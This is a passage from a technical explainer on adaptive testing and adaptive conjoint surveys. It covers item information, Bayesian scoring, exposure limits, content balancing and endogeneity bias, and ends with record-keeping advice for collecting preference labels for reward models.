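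$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{u}{P}\,aP(1-P) - \frac{1-u}{1-P}\,aP(1-P) = a(u - P)$$

Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over the two possible answers. Since $u$ is 1 with probability $P$, the average of $(u-P)^2$ is $P(1-P)$, and the information is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The second factor is largest at even odds, as in the conjoint formula of Sauré and Vielma. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 that matches a person's ability gives $2.25 \times 0.25 = 0.5625$ units of information. If the item is one unit too easy, the person passes it 82 percent of the time and the information falls to about 0.336. An item one unit too hard gives the same amount.

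If answers are related only through ability, information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A standard error of one third requires 9 units of information, which takes 16 matched items, about 27 items that are one unit off in difficulty, or 89 that are two units off. Simulations in *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* give similar results. Reaching a standard error of 0.3, which requires about 11 units of information, took fewer than 17 items on average for most abilities, or about 0.65 units per item.

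Discrimination affects both the amount of information and where on the scale an item provides it.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 1.5 | Discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 2.250 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.336 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.022 |

The most discriminating item gives nine times as much information as the least discriminating one when their difficulty matches the person's ability, but only a fifth as much when their difficulty is two units away.

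The standard selection rule, maximum information, selects the unused item with the most information at the current ability estimate. The ASVAB's designers sorted the item bank by information at 37 ability levels in advance, so the program only has to look up the nearest level. The rule treats the calibrated values as exact, even though it favours items whose discrimination was overestimated.

### Turning answers into an estimate

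After each answer, the program has to revise its estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the recorded answers most probable. At that point the slopes for all the items cancel out:

$$\sum_i a_i(u_i - P_i) = 0$$

If someone has answered every item correctly so far, each $u_i$ is 1 and every term is positive, however high $\theta$ is, so the equation has no solution. That is why the estimate is infinite after a single correct answer. If every answer so far is wrong, the estimate is negative infinity.

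A Bayesian estimate stays finite because of its prior. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability solves

$$\sum_i a_i(u_i - P_i) = \theta$$

After one correct answer to an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, the ability estimate is 0.49. Olea and colleagues' program gets a finite estimate without a prior by adding two invented responses to every record: a correct answer to a very easy item and a wrong answer to a very hard one.

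The designers of the ASVAB chose Bayesian scoring throughout because maximum likelihood could fail to give an estimate and the likelihood curve could have two peaks. When they rescored data from an earlier study by maximum likelihood, the scores also predicted success in military training less well. During the test, the program uses a quick approximation whose result depends slightly on the order of the items. It computes the final score by a different method, so that two people who give the same answers to the same items get the same score, whatever the order.

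A prior pulls scores towards the average, most strongly when there are few answers. To keep weak applicants from exploiting this by stopping after one or two questions, the ASVAB scores unfinished tests roughly as if the applicant had guessed the rest at random. In a study of 6,859 people, at least 98 percent finished each adaptive subtest.

### When a strong student slips early

Suppose a student with an ability of 2 misreads the first item, which has a difficulty of 0, and gets it wrong, then answers every later item correctly. Every item has a discrimination of 1.5, and the bank always has one whose difficulty matches the current Bayesian estimate of the student's ability. The table compares this student's estimates with those of someone who got every item right, including the first.

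| Items answered | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The slip lowers the student's estimated ability, as it would in any test, and also makes the next questions too easy. The second item has a difficulty of about −0.5 and gives only 0.05 units of information about a student with an ability of 2, compared with 0.19 for the item that would have followed a correct answer. The student passes it, as almost any good student would, so the result does little to refine the estimate.

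The estimate recovers with enough items, but a real test may end too soon. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by strong students could lead to considerable underestimates even in tests of 45 items. Estimates for weak students who began with lucky guesses were much less biased. The usual model for multiple-choice items helps explain the difference. It includes a third parameter, the chance that someone who knows nothing guesses correctly, so a lucky answer counts for less. But it has no parameter for carelessness, and in the model the chance that a very able person answers an easy item correctly approaches 100 percent.

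A four-parameter model adds that allowance:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess, and $d$, slightly below 1, is the highest chance of passing anyone can have. Suppose an item has a difficulty of −1, a discrimination of 1.5 and $c = 0$. A person with an ability of 0 is about 17 times as likely to fail it as a person with an ability of 2 if $d = 1$, but less than four times as likely if $d = 0.95$. Later answers can therefore outweigh a failure sooner when $d$ is 0.95. The probabilistic polyhedral method allows for mistakes in much the same way.

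Rulison and Loken found that the four-parameter model, combined with a weaker prior, reduced both the bias and the overall error for strong students who started badly. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* reports that Barton and Lord judged the model unfavourably in 1981, and that research on it then stalled for about a quarter of a century. The paper also cites simulations in which strong students' occasional errors on easy items caused sizeable biases in fixed tests, so adaptive selection is not the only cause of such bias.

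Other robust estimators keep the model and give suspicious answers less weight. Mislevy and Bock's biweight estimator of 1982 weights each answer in proportion to its apparent value and gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood when no answer looks odd. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (Gao, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives more weight to items whose difficulty is close to the person's ability. Once the strong student's estimate has risen, the misread first question is far from it and counts for little. In the paper's simulations, this improved estimates both for people with aberrant answers and for people who answered normally. Weighting can reduce a slip's effect on the score, but it can't recover the part of the test already used on the easy questions that followed.

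### Keeping the questions secret

If everyone starts at the same estimate and the program always picks the most informative item, everyone gets the same first question. The second is one of two, and the third is one of at most four. People who have taken the test can pass these questions on to people who haven't. Much of an expensive item bank also goes unused, and *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes the unused items as wasted. In simulations by Lim and Han, selecting items by maximum information left 35.6 percent of a 360-item bank unused.

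The simplest remedy is to pick at random from the best few items. An early version of the military test chose the first item from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on, until the fifth item was the best one available. This made the sequence harder to predict but still overused the best items. A similar method, called "randomesque" selection, is widely used, according to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, though it may not keep every item's frequency of use below a chosen limit.

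In 1985, Sympson and Hetter devised a method for the ASVAB that limits how often the test shows each item. Each item gets a number $K$ between 0 and 1. When the program selects an item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item only if that number is no higher than $K$. Otherwise it sets the item aside for that person and tries the next best.

The designers find the values of $K$ by simulation. They start with every $K$ at 1, give the test to 1,900 simulated applicants and record the share $P(S)$ for whom the program selects each item. If the limit is $r$ and $P(S)$ exceeds it, the new value is

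$$K = \frac{r}{P(S)}$$

If the limit is one third, an item that the program selects for 60 percent of applicants gets a $K$ of 0.56. But each time the program sets this item aside, it selects another, which may then exceed the limit, so the designers repeat the simulation with the new values of $K$. In the paragraph comprehension test, the most-used item went to every applicant in the first round, 54 percent in the second, 41 percent in the third and 36 percent in the fourth. After that, the figure stayed at about 35 or 36 percent, slightly above the limit.

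In the ASVAB simulations, the limits reduced precision very little in arithmetic and more in paragraph comprehension, mainly for people of average ability. Even with the limits, short adaptive tests were more reliable than longer paper tests. Reliability here is the correlation between two simulated sittings by the same people, and the adaptive figures are for the first of two forms.

| Subtest | Adaptive items | Paper items | Adaptive reliability | Paper reliability |
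|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 15 | 25 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 15 | 30 | 0.924 | 0.891 |
| Word knowledge | 15 | 35 | 0.934 | 0.902 |
| Paragraph comprehension | 10 | 15 | 0.847 | 0.758 |
| Shop information | 10 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.651 |

These simulations assume that the model is true and that the calibrated values are exact. The Defense Manpower Data Center concedes that real test-takers almost certainly violate such assumptions to some extent.

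An item can still leak when its overall use is limited, because people of similar ability may all see it. For example, an item that only 5 percent of people see might be shown to every one of the strongest 5 percent. Sharpnack and colleagues therefore limited how often people see an item both overall and within groups of similar ability. A common overall ceiling for high-stakes tests is about 20 percent, but they aimed for 1 percent overall and 10 percent within any ability group.

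Their program selects each item with probability proportional to $w r^{\beta}$, where $r$ is the item's expected information and $w$ is a weight that makes overused items less likely to be chosen. If $\beta = 0$ and the weights are equal, every item is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the program becomes more likely to choose the item with the most expected information. With $\beta = 2$, an item with twice the expected information of another item of equal weight is four times as likely to be chosen.

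The same program needs no separate calibration. It predicts a new item's difficulty and discrimination from features such as how common the word is, and it keeps a probability distribution for each instead of a single value. Before choosing each item, it draws values at random from these distributions. Sometimes it draws a high discrimination for an uncertain item and selects it, which lets the program collect the answers needed to calibrate that item. When scoring, the program averages over the uncertainty, so a poorly known item changes the estimate less.

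In 100,000 simulated sessions, this exploration barely reduced accuracy. For completing words in a passage, scores correlated at 0.886 with true ability, compared with 0.889 when the program used single best values. The most-used items slightly exceeded their limit, at 1.1 to 1.2 percent. However, the simulation drew the items' true properties from the same distributions the program used, so the program's uncertainty about them was exactly right, which may not be the case with real items.

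### Covering the syllabus

Selecting items by maximum information doesn't take their topics into account. If a science test has better questions on biology than on physics, two equally able people may get different mixes of topics and different scores. Test designers prevent this with content balancing, which fixes how many items come from each topic. The ASVAB's science test alternates between life science and physical science and ends with one chemistry item.

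Its designers didn't do this for every subject. In arithmetic, the items that applicants could answer from everyday experience had an average difficulty of −2.37, and those that needed schooling averaged 0.30. An adaptive test already gives the everyday items to weak applicants and the schooling items to strong ones. Requiring equal numbers of each would have made weak applicants answer hard questions that revealed little about them. Life science and physical science items were about equally hard, so choosing items by difficulty alone would not have produced a sensible mixture.

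Licensing examinations often have too many content rules for a simple rotation. If a program takes the best item at each step, it may reach a point near the end where no remaining item satisfies all the rules. The shadow-test method avoids this by assembling a complete test before each question. This test includes the items already answered, obeys every rule and is as informative as possible at the current estimate. The program asks the best unused item from it, then assembles a new test after the answer. Because each item comes from a complete test that obeys the rules, there is always a way to finish without breaking them.

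Such constraints reduce accuracy most when the item bank is small. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) used a physics test with only 30 items. For adaptive tests of five items, content balancing and exposure limits together raised the average error from 0.277 to 0.317, or 14 percent. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of test length, this increase is equivalent to losing about one question in four.

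### Saving the best items for later

Choosing items by maximum information overuses highly discriminating items, which are often a poor choice at the start of a test. When the estimate may still be off by two units, an item with a discrimination of 3 can be worse than one with a discrimination of 1. Some programs therefore sort the bank by discrimination and begin with the least discriminating items, a method called a-stratification. Olea and colleagues used a more gradual version that gives information increasing weight as the test goes on. Starting with less discriminating items also reduces the effect of an early careless mistake, though Rulison and Loken found that the four-parameter model did slightly better at that.

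Lim and Han simulated 50,000 candidates to measure how holding back discriminating items affects test length and accuracy. All the tests used the shadow method and had at least 32 items, then stopped when the standard error reached 0.2 or at 48 items. Tests that chose items by maximum information averaged 33.7 items. Three versions that held back the discriminating items and added some random choice averaged 41.2 to 42.5, roughly a quarter more. The typical error in the final scores differed by at most 0.007 across all the methods. The best of the three versions assembled two shadow tests at a time, with no items in common except those already given, and cut the unused share of the bank from 35.6 percent to 5.0 percent.

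Holding items back without the random choice was about as efficient but left 20.3 percent of the bank unused, so the random choice produced much of the improvement with little loss of efficiency. An organisation that pays for new items may well accept a longer test in return. It has less reason to in a low-stakes questionnaire, where nobody is trying to steal the questions.

Item difficulty may also affect test-takers' morale. Choosing items for maximum information gives people items they pass about half the time, which can be an unpleasant surprise for a good student. *Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Akhtar, 2024) combined 11 studies and found no overall difference between adaptive and fixed tests in motivation and anxiety. Adaptive tests with deliberately easier items had a small advantage of 0.22 standard deviations, but only two studies tested them. Easier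 items also provide less information, so the test needs more of them. At a 70 percent pass rate, $P(1-P)$ is 0.21 instead of 0.25, which means about 19 percent more items. At 80 percent, the test needs 56 percent more.

### Adapting by block

A multistage test adapts between blocks of questions instead of after each question. Everyone answers the same first block, or one of several equivalent ones, and their score on it determines whether the next block is easier or harder. Test developers assemble the blocks in advance, so they can check the content of every possible test before anyone takes it.

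Suppose a test has two blocks of ten items, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The first block has a difficulty of 0, and the second has a difficulty of either −1 or 1. For a person with an ability of 1, the first block gives 3.4 units of information and the harder second block gives 5.6, for a standard error of 0.33. A fixed test of twenty items at difficulty 0 would give 0.39. Twenty perfectly matched items would give 0.30, though no real adaptive test could match every item, because the person's ability is unknown at the start. In this example, choosing the right second block therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement. If the same person does badly on the first block and is sent to the easier second block, the standard error is 0.48, which is worse than with no adaptation, and there is no later block in which to correct the mistake.

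Multistage tests also let people review their answers to a block before the program uses them to choose the next block. A test that adapts after every answer usually forbids review, because each answer has already determined the next question and because some people might answer wrongly on purpose and correct themselves later. Test-takers dislike the ban. Olea and colleagues let about half of their students review their answers at the end, in both adaptive and fixed tests. Anxiety fell slightly among those students and rose slightly among the others. Scores rose after the review, with no significant loss of precision.

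*Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* found that a multistage test with three pathways measured ability more precisely than a conventional, non-adaptive computer test and produced fewer aberrant answers. The study therefore shows a benefit of adapting by block, but not how much precision a test loses by adapting after each block instead of after each item.

Large testing programmes use both designs. The SAT (for American college entrance) and the GRE (for graduate school) adapt by block, though the GRE used to adapt question by question. The NCLEX still adapts question by question, and its length varies. The vocabulary tasks that Sharpnack and colleagues describe for the Duolingo English Test also adapt this way, with 18 items of one kind and 9 of the other. The official ASVAB website describes a test that starts with a question of medium difficulty and adjusts after every answer.

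## How adaptive selection distorts estimates

Adaptive surveys and tests choose later questions using estimates from earlier answers, and those estimates contain errors. An early error can change which questions come next, and the later answers may then fail to cancel it out, even if the person is honest and the model describes them correctly. The resulting systematic error is called endogeneity bias. In the 2000s, marketing researchers disagreed about whether this bias matters in conjoint surveys.

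### Two questions about a laptop

In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia start with a survey small enough to work out by hand. Suppose low weight is worth 30 points to a laptop buyer and a long-lasting battery is worth 20. The buyer answers each question with a graded response, the difference in points between two laptops. The program begins with a balanced pair, a light laptop with an ordinary battery and a heavy one with a long-lasting battery. The light laptop is really worth 10 points more, but the buyer answers $10 + e$, where the error $e$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

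The program then asks about one feature by itself. To keep the pair as balanced as possible, it picks the feature that looks less valuable after the first answer, which is usually the battery. The second answer gives the value of the battery, and adding the first answer to it gives the value of low weight. But if $e$ is below −10, the first answer is negative, so low weight looks less valuable. The program then asks about low weight instead and subtracts the first answer to get the value of the battery. In both cases, errors in the second answer average zero.

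| First error | Chance | Second question | Average estimate for low weight | Average estimate for battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above −10 | 84% | Battery | 32.9 | 20.0 |
| Below −10 | 16% | Low weight | 30.0 | 35.3 |
| All cases | 100% | | 32.4 | 22.4 |

The estimate for the feature in the second question is unbiased, while the estimate for the other feature includes the error from the first question. Low weight's estimate includes that error only when it is above −10, and such errors are positive on average, so low weight tends to be overestimated. The battery's estimate includes the error only when it is below −10, and because the error is subtracted, the battery is overestimated too.

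Write $d$ for the true difference between the partworths, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the error, $f$ for its density and $\varphi$ for the standard normal density. The bias in the larger partworth is

$$\int_{-d}^{\infty} e\, f(e)\, de = \sigma\, \varphi(d/\sigma) = 10 \times 0.242 = 2.42$$

The bias in the smaller partworth is $-\int_{-\infty}^{-d} e\, f(e)\, de$. This is also 2.42, because the error averages zero over its whole range. That is 8 percent of the larger partworth, 30, but 12 percent of the smaller one, 20, so the smaller partworth has the larger relative bias. The proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* covers any zero-mean error distribution, but its closing sentence mistakenly gives the larger relative bias to the larger partworth.

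If the program always asked about the battery second, both estimates would be right on average. The bias also shrinks when the program is unlikely to confuse the two features. For partworths of 60 and 40, it is only 0.54 points.

### The winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia find that balanced questions bias estimated partworths upward, an effect similar to what economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field, the winner is often the one that overestimated the field's value the most. With balanced questions, the program picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference out of many possible pairs. Some predictions are small because the two options really are close, and others are small by mistake. On average, the true difference is therefore larger than predicted, and an answer showing that larger difference pushes the estimated partworths up.

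Hauser and Toubia could not prove this for surveys of realistic size, so they simulated 1,000 respondents who each rated ten features and then answered ten of ACA's pairs. The true partworths were spread evenly between 0 and 100. The estimates were 4.2 points too high on average. The bias was only 0.1 when the program ignored balance and picked at random from the same candidate pairs. It was 0.2 when Hauser and Toubia kept ACA's pairs but drew new errors for the answers, so that the choice of pairs no longer depended on those errors. So the bias required both adaptation and balance.

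They also restricted the program to pairs with the same number of desirable features on each side. An unexpected answer to such a pair raises some partworths about as much as it lowers others, and the bias disappeared here too. Asking more questions did not help in a survey of practical length, because the bias grew for about the first 20 questions and then levelled off. It would disappear if a respondent answered all 1,470 possible pairs.

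In another simulation, with true partworths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the estimates were 18 percent too high for the smallest and 12 percent too high for the largest. An equal percentage error in every partworth would not change a feature's estimated value in money, which is what a company cares about. But price had one of the small partworths, so its estimate was too high by a larger percentage than those of most other features. The best feature was worth 150 dollars to buyers but appeared to be worth 142. A company that could add it for 145 dollars would wrongly have left it out.

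### Balance suits choices better than graded answers

Besides adding some bias, balanced questions tend to make estimates less precise when answers are graded. Suppose a buyer's partworths for three features are 30, 20 and 10, and the program offers the first feature against the other two together. Apart from error, the buyer answers 0. A buyer with partworths twice as large would also answer 0, and both would answer 0 to any other perfectly balanced pair. The researcher therefore learns the ratios between the partworths but not their size.

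Let each row of $X$ describe one pair, as $z$ did for ACA, and let $w$ be the vector of true partworths. The precision of the estimates depends on $X^\top X$. If every pair is perfectly balanced, $Xw = 0$, so $X^\top X$ has no inverse and the uncertainty about the partworths is infinite in the direction of $w$. ACA's pairs are only roughly balanced, so the loss of precision is limited. In the simulation with partworths from 10 to 100, they were 26.5 percent less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design.

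A choice carries less information than a graded answer, and the gap widens as the odds become more uneven. The factor $P(1-P)$ in the information formula falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.09 if the buyer picks one laptop 90 percent of the time, so the question yields almost two thirds less information. A graded answer does not lose information this way as long as its error stays the same size and it does not reach the end of the scale. An answer of "50 points better, give or take 10" is as precise as "equal, give or take 10".

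Perfect balance is a mistake even for choice questions. Buyers with partworths of 30, 20 and 10 and buyers with twice those values would both choose at random, so their answers could not be used to distinguish them. But Huber and Zwerina's improved design, with 11 balanced pairs out of 15, was 33 percent more efficient than an orthogonal design with none. Hauser and Toubia proved that the best two-option choice questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately, and they found no sign of the ACA bias in adaptive choice questions. In simulations of 200 people answering 16 questions each, the original polyhedral method showed no significant relative bias compared with an orthogonal design. Toubia and Hauser had developed that method, so independent tests would be useful.

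### Results from real respondents

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed an experiment on laptop bags, in which people were randomly assigned to answer either fixed orthogonal questions (88 people) or questions chosen by ACA (80 people). Both groups gave graded answers to 16 pairs. The ACA partworths were 42 percent larger on average. The estimated value of a handle to buyers was about 16 dollars with the orthogonal questions and about 28 dollars with ACA. A company considering a handle for 20 dollars would have reached opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used.

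That difference is too large for endogeneity bias alone, which was 12 to 18 percent in their simulations. The two groups contained different people, and three of the ten partworths were smaller under ACA, which the theory does not predict. Small partworths tended to increase proportionally more under ACA, as expected, but this pattern was far from significant. People may also stretch their answers to use the whole scale when every pair is close, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991. This would raise the partworths too.

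In the laptop-bag data, the estimated response error was 16 percent larger for ACA's questions than for the orthogonal ones, although defenders of balanced questions had hoped that difficult comparisons would make people think harder and answer more accurately. Hauser and Toubia still expect the problem to affect only decisions that are very sensitive to the partworths, because response error was about 21 percent of total utility, roughly as large as the bias and the loss of efficiency.

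### The opposite bias from pooling people

So far, each person's partworths have come from that person's own answers. If an analyst instead fits one set of partworths to everybody's answers, adaptive questions can bias those estimates downwards.

Suppose buyers answer without error but have different tastes. Low weight and a long-lasting battery are each worth between 15 and 45 points, with every value equally common, so the average is 30 for both. After the first comparison, the program asks each buyer about the feature they value less. So the direct answers about low weight all come from people who care less about it than about the battery, and those answers average 25. Fitting a single set of partworths to these answers gives 25 for each feature. More generally, if values are spread evenly within $\delta$ points of the mean, the average answer is too low by $\delta/3$.

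In Hauser and Toubia's larger simulation, pooling lowered the partworth estimates by 41 percent. Rescaling them to a common average left the smallest 50 percent too low and the largest 7 percent too high. With the laptop-bag data, pooled ACA estimates were 53 percent lower than the orthogonal ones, although the averages of the individual estimates had been higher.

Pooling distorts the estimates because it ignores differences between people. In the example with no errors, each buyer's two answers reveal both of that buyer's partworths exactly. If the first answer is −10 and low weight is worth 20, the battery must be worth 30. An analyst who does this for every buyer and averages the results gets 30 for both features. Reward models usually pool labellers, so their estimates could be distorted in the same way if a program chooses each labeller's pairs based on that labeller's earlier answers.

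### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that analysts can ignore endogeneity once they have collected the data. Their argument relies on the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data as a function of the unknown partworths. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the information in the data about those partworths. Bayesian analysis follows the principle automatically.

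Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the buyer's two answers, let $x_2$ be the second question, and let $Q$ be the probability that the program asks it. The first question is fixed, so the likelihood is

$$P(a_1, x_2, a_2 \mid w) = P(a_1 \mid w) \times Q(x_2 \mid a_1) \times P(a_2 \mid x_2, w)$$

The program can use the buyer's first answer but not the buyer's true partworths $w$, so the middle factor does not contain $w$. It multiplies the likelihood by the same constant whatever the partworths are, which changes neither the best-fitting partworths nor a Bayesian's conclusions. The analyst can treat the questions as if they had been fixed in advance.

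This is consistent with the bias of 2.42 points because the two results are averages over different things. Suppose a buyer's first answer is 13, so the program asks about the battery, and the second answer is 20, which we treat as exact to keep the arithmetic simple. The best estimate for low weight is then 33. If the value of low weight varies widely across buyers and every value is about equally common, the true value averages 33 among buyers who would give these two answers, so subtracting 2.42 would make the estimate worse.

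Hauser and Toubia instead imagine repeatedly surveying one buyer, with partworths of 30 and 20. If the first answer makes low weight look much too unattractive, the program asks about it directly and corrects the mistake. If low weight looks too attractive, the program asks about the battery and the mistake remains. The remaining errors for low weight are therefore mostly overestimates. Adaptation also reduces the typical error for low weight, which is 7.7 points with exact second answers, compared with 10 if the program always asked about the battery. The typical error for the battery rises from 0 to 6.3, and the total squared error is 100 in both designs.

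An estimate can be biased over repeated surveys and still be the right conclusion from one buyer's answers. This distinction matters when the analyst combines buyers. If 1,000 buyers all have partworths of 30 and 20, the average of their separate estimates for low weight is about 32.4, and adding more buyers doesn't change that. Fitting one model to all 2,000 answers gives estimates that approach 30 and 20 as the number of buyers grows. If the buyers differ, the model must also describe how their tastes vary, as hierarchical Bayes does, or the pooled estimates will again be biased.

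### When the selection rule can be ignored

*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from graded answers to choices and set out when it holds. The standard is consistency, meaning that estimates approach the truth as the amount of data grows, though they may be biased in small samples. To meet it, the process must start with questions that do not depend on the person's preferences, such as random ones, and the analysis must include every answer that influenced a later question.

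In a simulation, a recommender system showed each of 10,000 users 16 menus of three travel plans, and users could decline all three. The first two menus were random. After that, the system showed the three plans, out of ten, that it predicted the user would like best. The table gives two of the estimated averages, in hundreds of dollars. The true average is 1.00 for including public transport and −0.50 for having any plan at all, before counting its features.

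| Last menu used | Transport, all menus | Transport, first two dropped | Any plan, all menus | Any plan, first two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.33 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.18 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.51 | −0.42 |

By the third menu, users who like public transport are already seeing more plans that include it because of their early choices. A model fitted without those choices assumes that the menus are unrelated to users' preferences, and it nearly doubles the estimated value of transport. This distortion shrinks as more menus are recorded, because the later menus depend partly on choices that are in the data. After 14 menus, the distortion has disappeared from the estimate for transport but not from the estimate for the value of having any plan.

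Hauser and Toubia's simulation with partworths from 10 to 100 violates the second condition, because ACA used respondents' own ratings of the features to choose the pairs but the estimates left those ratings out. Danaf and colleagues point out that this alone can bias the results. Leaving out the ratings cannot explain the whole dispute, because the estimates from the two-question survey use all the answers and are still biased over repeated samples. The simulation with the 4.2-point bias also seems to have kept the ratings in its estimates.

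Danaf and colleagues make two further assumptions, which are harder to check. The set of options from which the program selects must not depend on the person's unknown preferences. A travel survey violates this assumption if it offers car trips only to people who own a car, because owning one partly reflects a liking for cars. The model of how people choose must also be correct, including how their tastes vary and whether those tastes change during the survey. The likelihood argument shows only that adaptive selection adds no new error to a correct model.

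### Tests that favour overrated items

In adaptive tests, the difficulty and discrimination of each item are also estimates, which adds another source of error. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so maximum-information selection favours items whose discrimination was overestimated. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe it as a hazard of any procedure that selects the best few from many uncertain candidates.

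Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, illustrate the effect with 100 identical simulated items, each with a true discrimination of 1.4. Calibration error spread the estimates from 1.29 to 1.52. An item estimated at 1.52 seems to give 18 percent more information than it does. For a fixed test made of the ten items that looked best, the estimated information was 20 percent too high.

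An adaptive test makes this selection again for every question. In 2000, van der Linden and Glas found that items calibrated on smaller samples appeared more often, because larger errors made more of them look excellent. Olea, Barrada and colleagues simulated 20-item tests based on an English grammar test developed in Spain in *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (2012). With a bank of 788 items calibrated on 500 people, more than 90 percent of the items shown to some people of middling ability had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half in tests with randomly chosen items.

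The adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30 percent over a wide range of abilities, and by nearly 40 percent in the worst case. With 1,000 people in the calibration sample, the overstatement was between 12 and 24 percent. A larger item bank made the problem worse because it offered more overrated items to choose from. The ability estimates stayed almost unbiased, so the main error was in the reported precision. If a test overstated its information by 30 percent and stopped at a reported standard error of 0.30, the true standard error would be about 0.34.

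Choosing items by difficulty alone almost eliminated the problem but made the scores less accurate. Starting with nearly random items and giving information more weight as the test went on reduced the share of overrated items by 5 to 10 percent at most ability levels, with no loss of accuracy. Limits on how often each item appears also help, but van der Linden and Glas found that the Sympson–Hetter limits used in the ASVAB solved only part of the problem.

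Another approach is to calibrate the bank twice, on separate groups of people. The program selects items with one set of estimates and computes scores and precision with the other. An item that looked good by chance in the first group is unlikely to look as good in the second. Van der Linden and Glas proposed a similar form of cross-validation. Calibrating twice requires more answers, or leaves fewer for each calibration.

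Veldkamp and Verschoor tried lowering the estimated information of the items that looked best, then letting the program select. In one simulation, calibration errors increased the typical error in ability estimates by 6 to 17 percent compared with using the true item values. With the correction, the increase was 5 to 9 percent. In another simulation, with a bank calibrated on 41,500 people, ordinary selection was about as accurate as the corrected methods or slightly better. The correction probably helps most when the calibration sample is small.

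### Reliable according to the wrong model

The reported precision can be wrong even when the calibration sample is large, because the IRT model itself may be wrong. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, tested this with 159 real exams taken by British and international students. At least 5,000 students took each exam, so calibration error was small.

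Benton, who works for the exam provider Cambridge University Press & Assessment, cut every exam to half its length in several ways. In the adaptive version, a program chose, one by one, which of a student's recorded answers to look at. Benton measured the quality of each shortened test by the IRT model's reliability estimate and by the test's correlation with students' results in other exams. The table converts each measure into the length of a randomly shortened test of equal quality, as a percentage of the full exam. The results are for an IRT model that allows items to differ in discrimination.

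| Half-length test | Judged by IRT reliability | Judged by results in other exams |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 81% | 69% |
| Best fixed selection | 71% | 66% |
| Random selection | 51% | 50% |

Measured by the model, adapting the questions to each student was worth another 10 percent of the exam's length compared with the best fixed selection, but measured by the other exams, it was worth only 3 percent. With a simpler model that gives equal discrimination to all items worth the same number of marks, the corresponding figures were 6 percent and 2 percent.

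When Benton repeated the analysis with simulated students who followed the IRT model exactly, the two measures agreed much more closely. The gap must therefore come from how real students depart from the model. The usual checks mostly failed to detect this, since 152 of the 159 exams met a standard threshold for good fit. Selecting items may also have changed what the test measured, for example by giving more weight to certain topics.

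These exams had a median of only 32 items, so the adaptive program had far fewer items to choose from than it would in a real item bank. Benton's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much a purpose-built adaptive test could save. But they are a good reason to distrust any saving calculated only from the model that also selected the questions, as in most simulations that compare adaptive methods.

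### What to keep when collecting labels

The likelihood argument does not depend on what people are comparing, so it also applies to preference labels. A company that uses a reward model to choose pairs can ignore the selection rule in later training if the rule used only recorded information, the later training includes all the labels the rule used, and the new model describes the labellers correctly. The company needs good records to check the first two conditions.

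| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The selection rule, the version of the reward model it used and any random seeds | To reconstruct why each pair appeared |
| All candidate pairs, including rejected ones, with their chances of selection | To see what the labels leave out |
| Every answer in order, including practice rounds, skipped pairs and labels that failed a quality check | To include everything that influenced later pairs |
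| An anonymous code for each labeller | To model differences between people |
| A random subset of pairs, marked as random | To start the process and to check the result |

A company can easily discard answers by accident. It might delete the first 50 labels from each person as practice, even though the program had already used them to choose the next 50 pairs. Or it might train a separate reward model on medical questions alone, even though labels on other subjects had helped select the medical pairs. Danaf and colleagues warn against the same mistake in travel surveys that alternate between urban and suburban trips. Fitting a separate model to each type of trip there gives inconsistent estimates. If the full data set is too big to process, they suggest using the complete histories of a subset of people. A company collecting labels would then drop all the labels from randomly chosen people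 instead of everyone's early labels.

If a language model trained on earlier labels writes the new responses, those responses depend on the labels, but the company can still account for this by keeping the labels. If labellers write their own prompts, the prompts may reflect tastes that no label records. For example, people who care about poetry will ask for more poems. The company should at least record who wrote each prompt, and it can give some of those prompts to other labellers.

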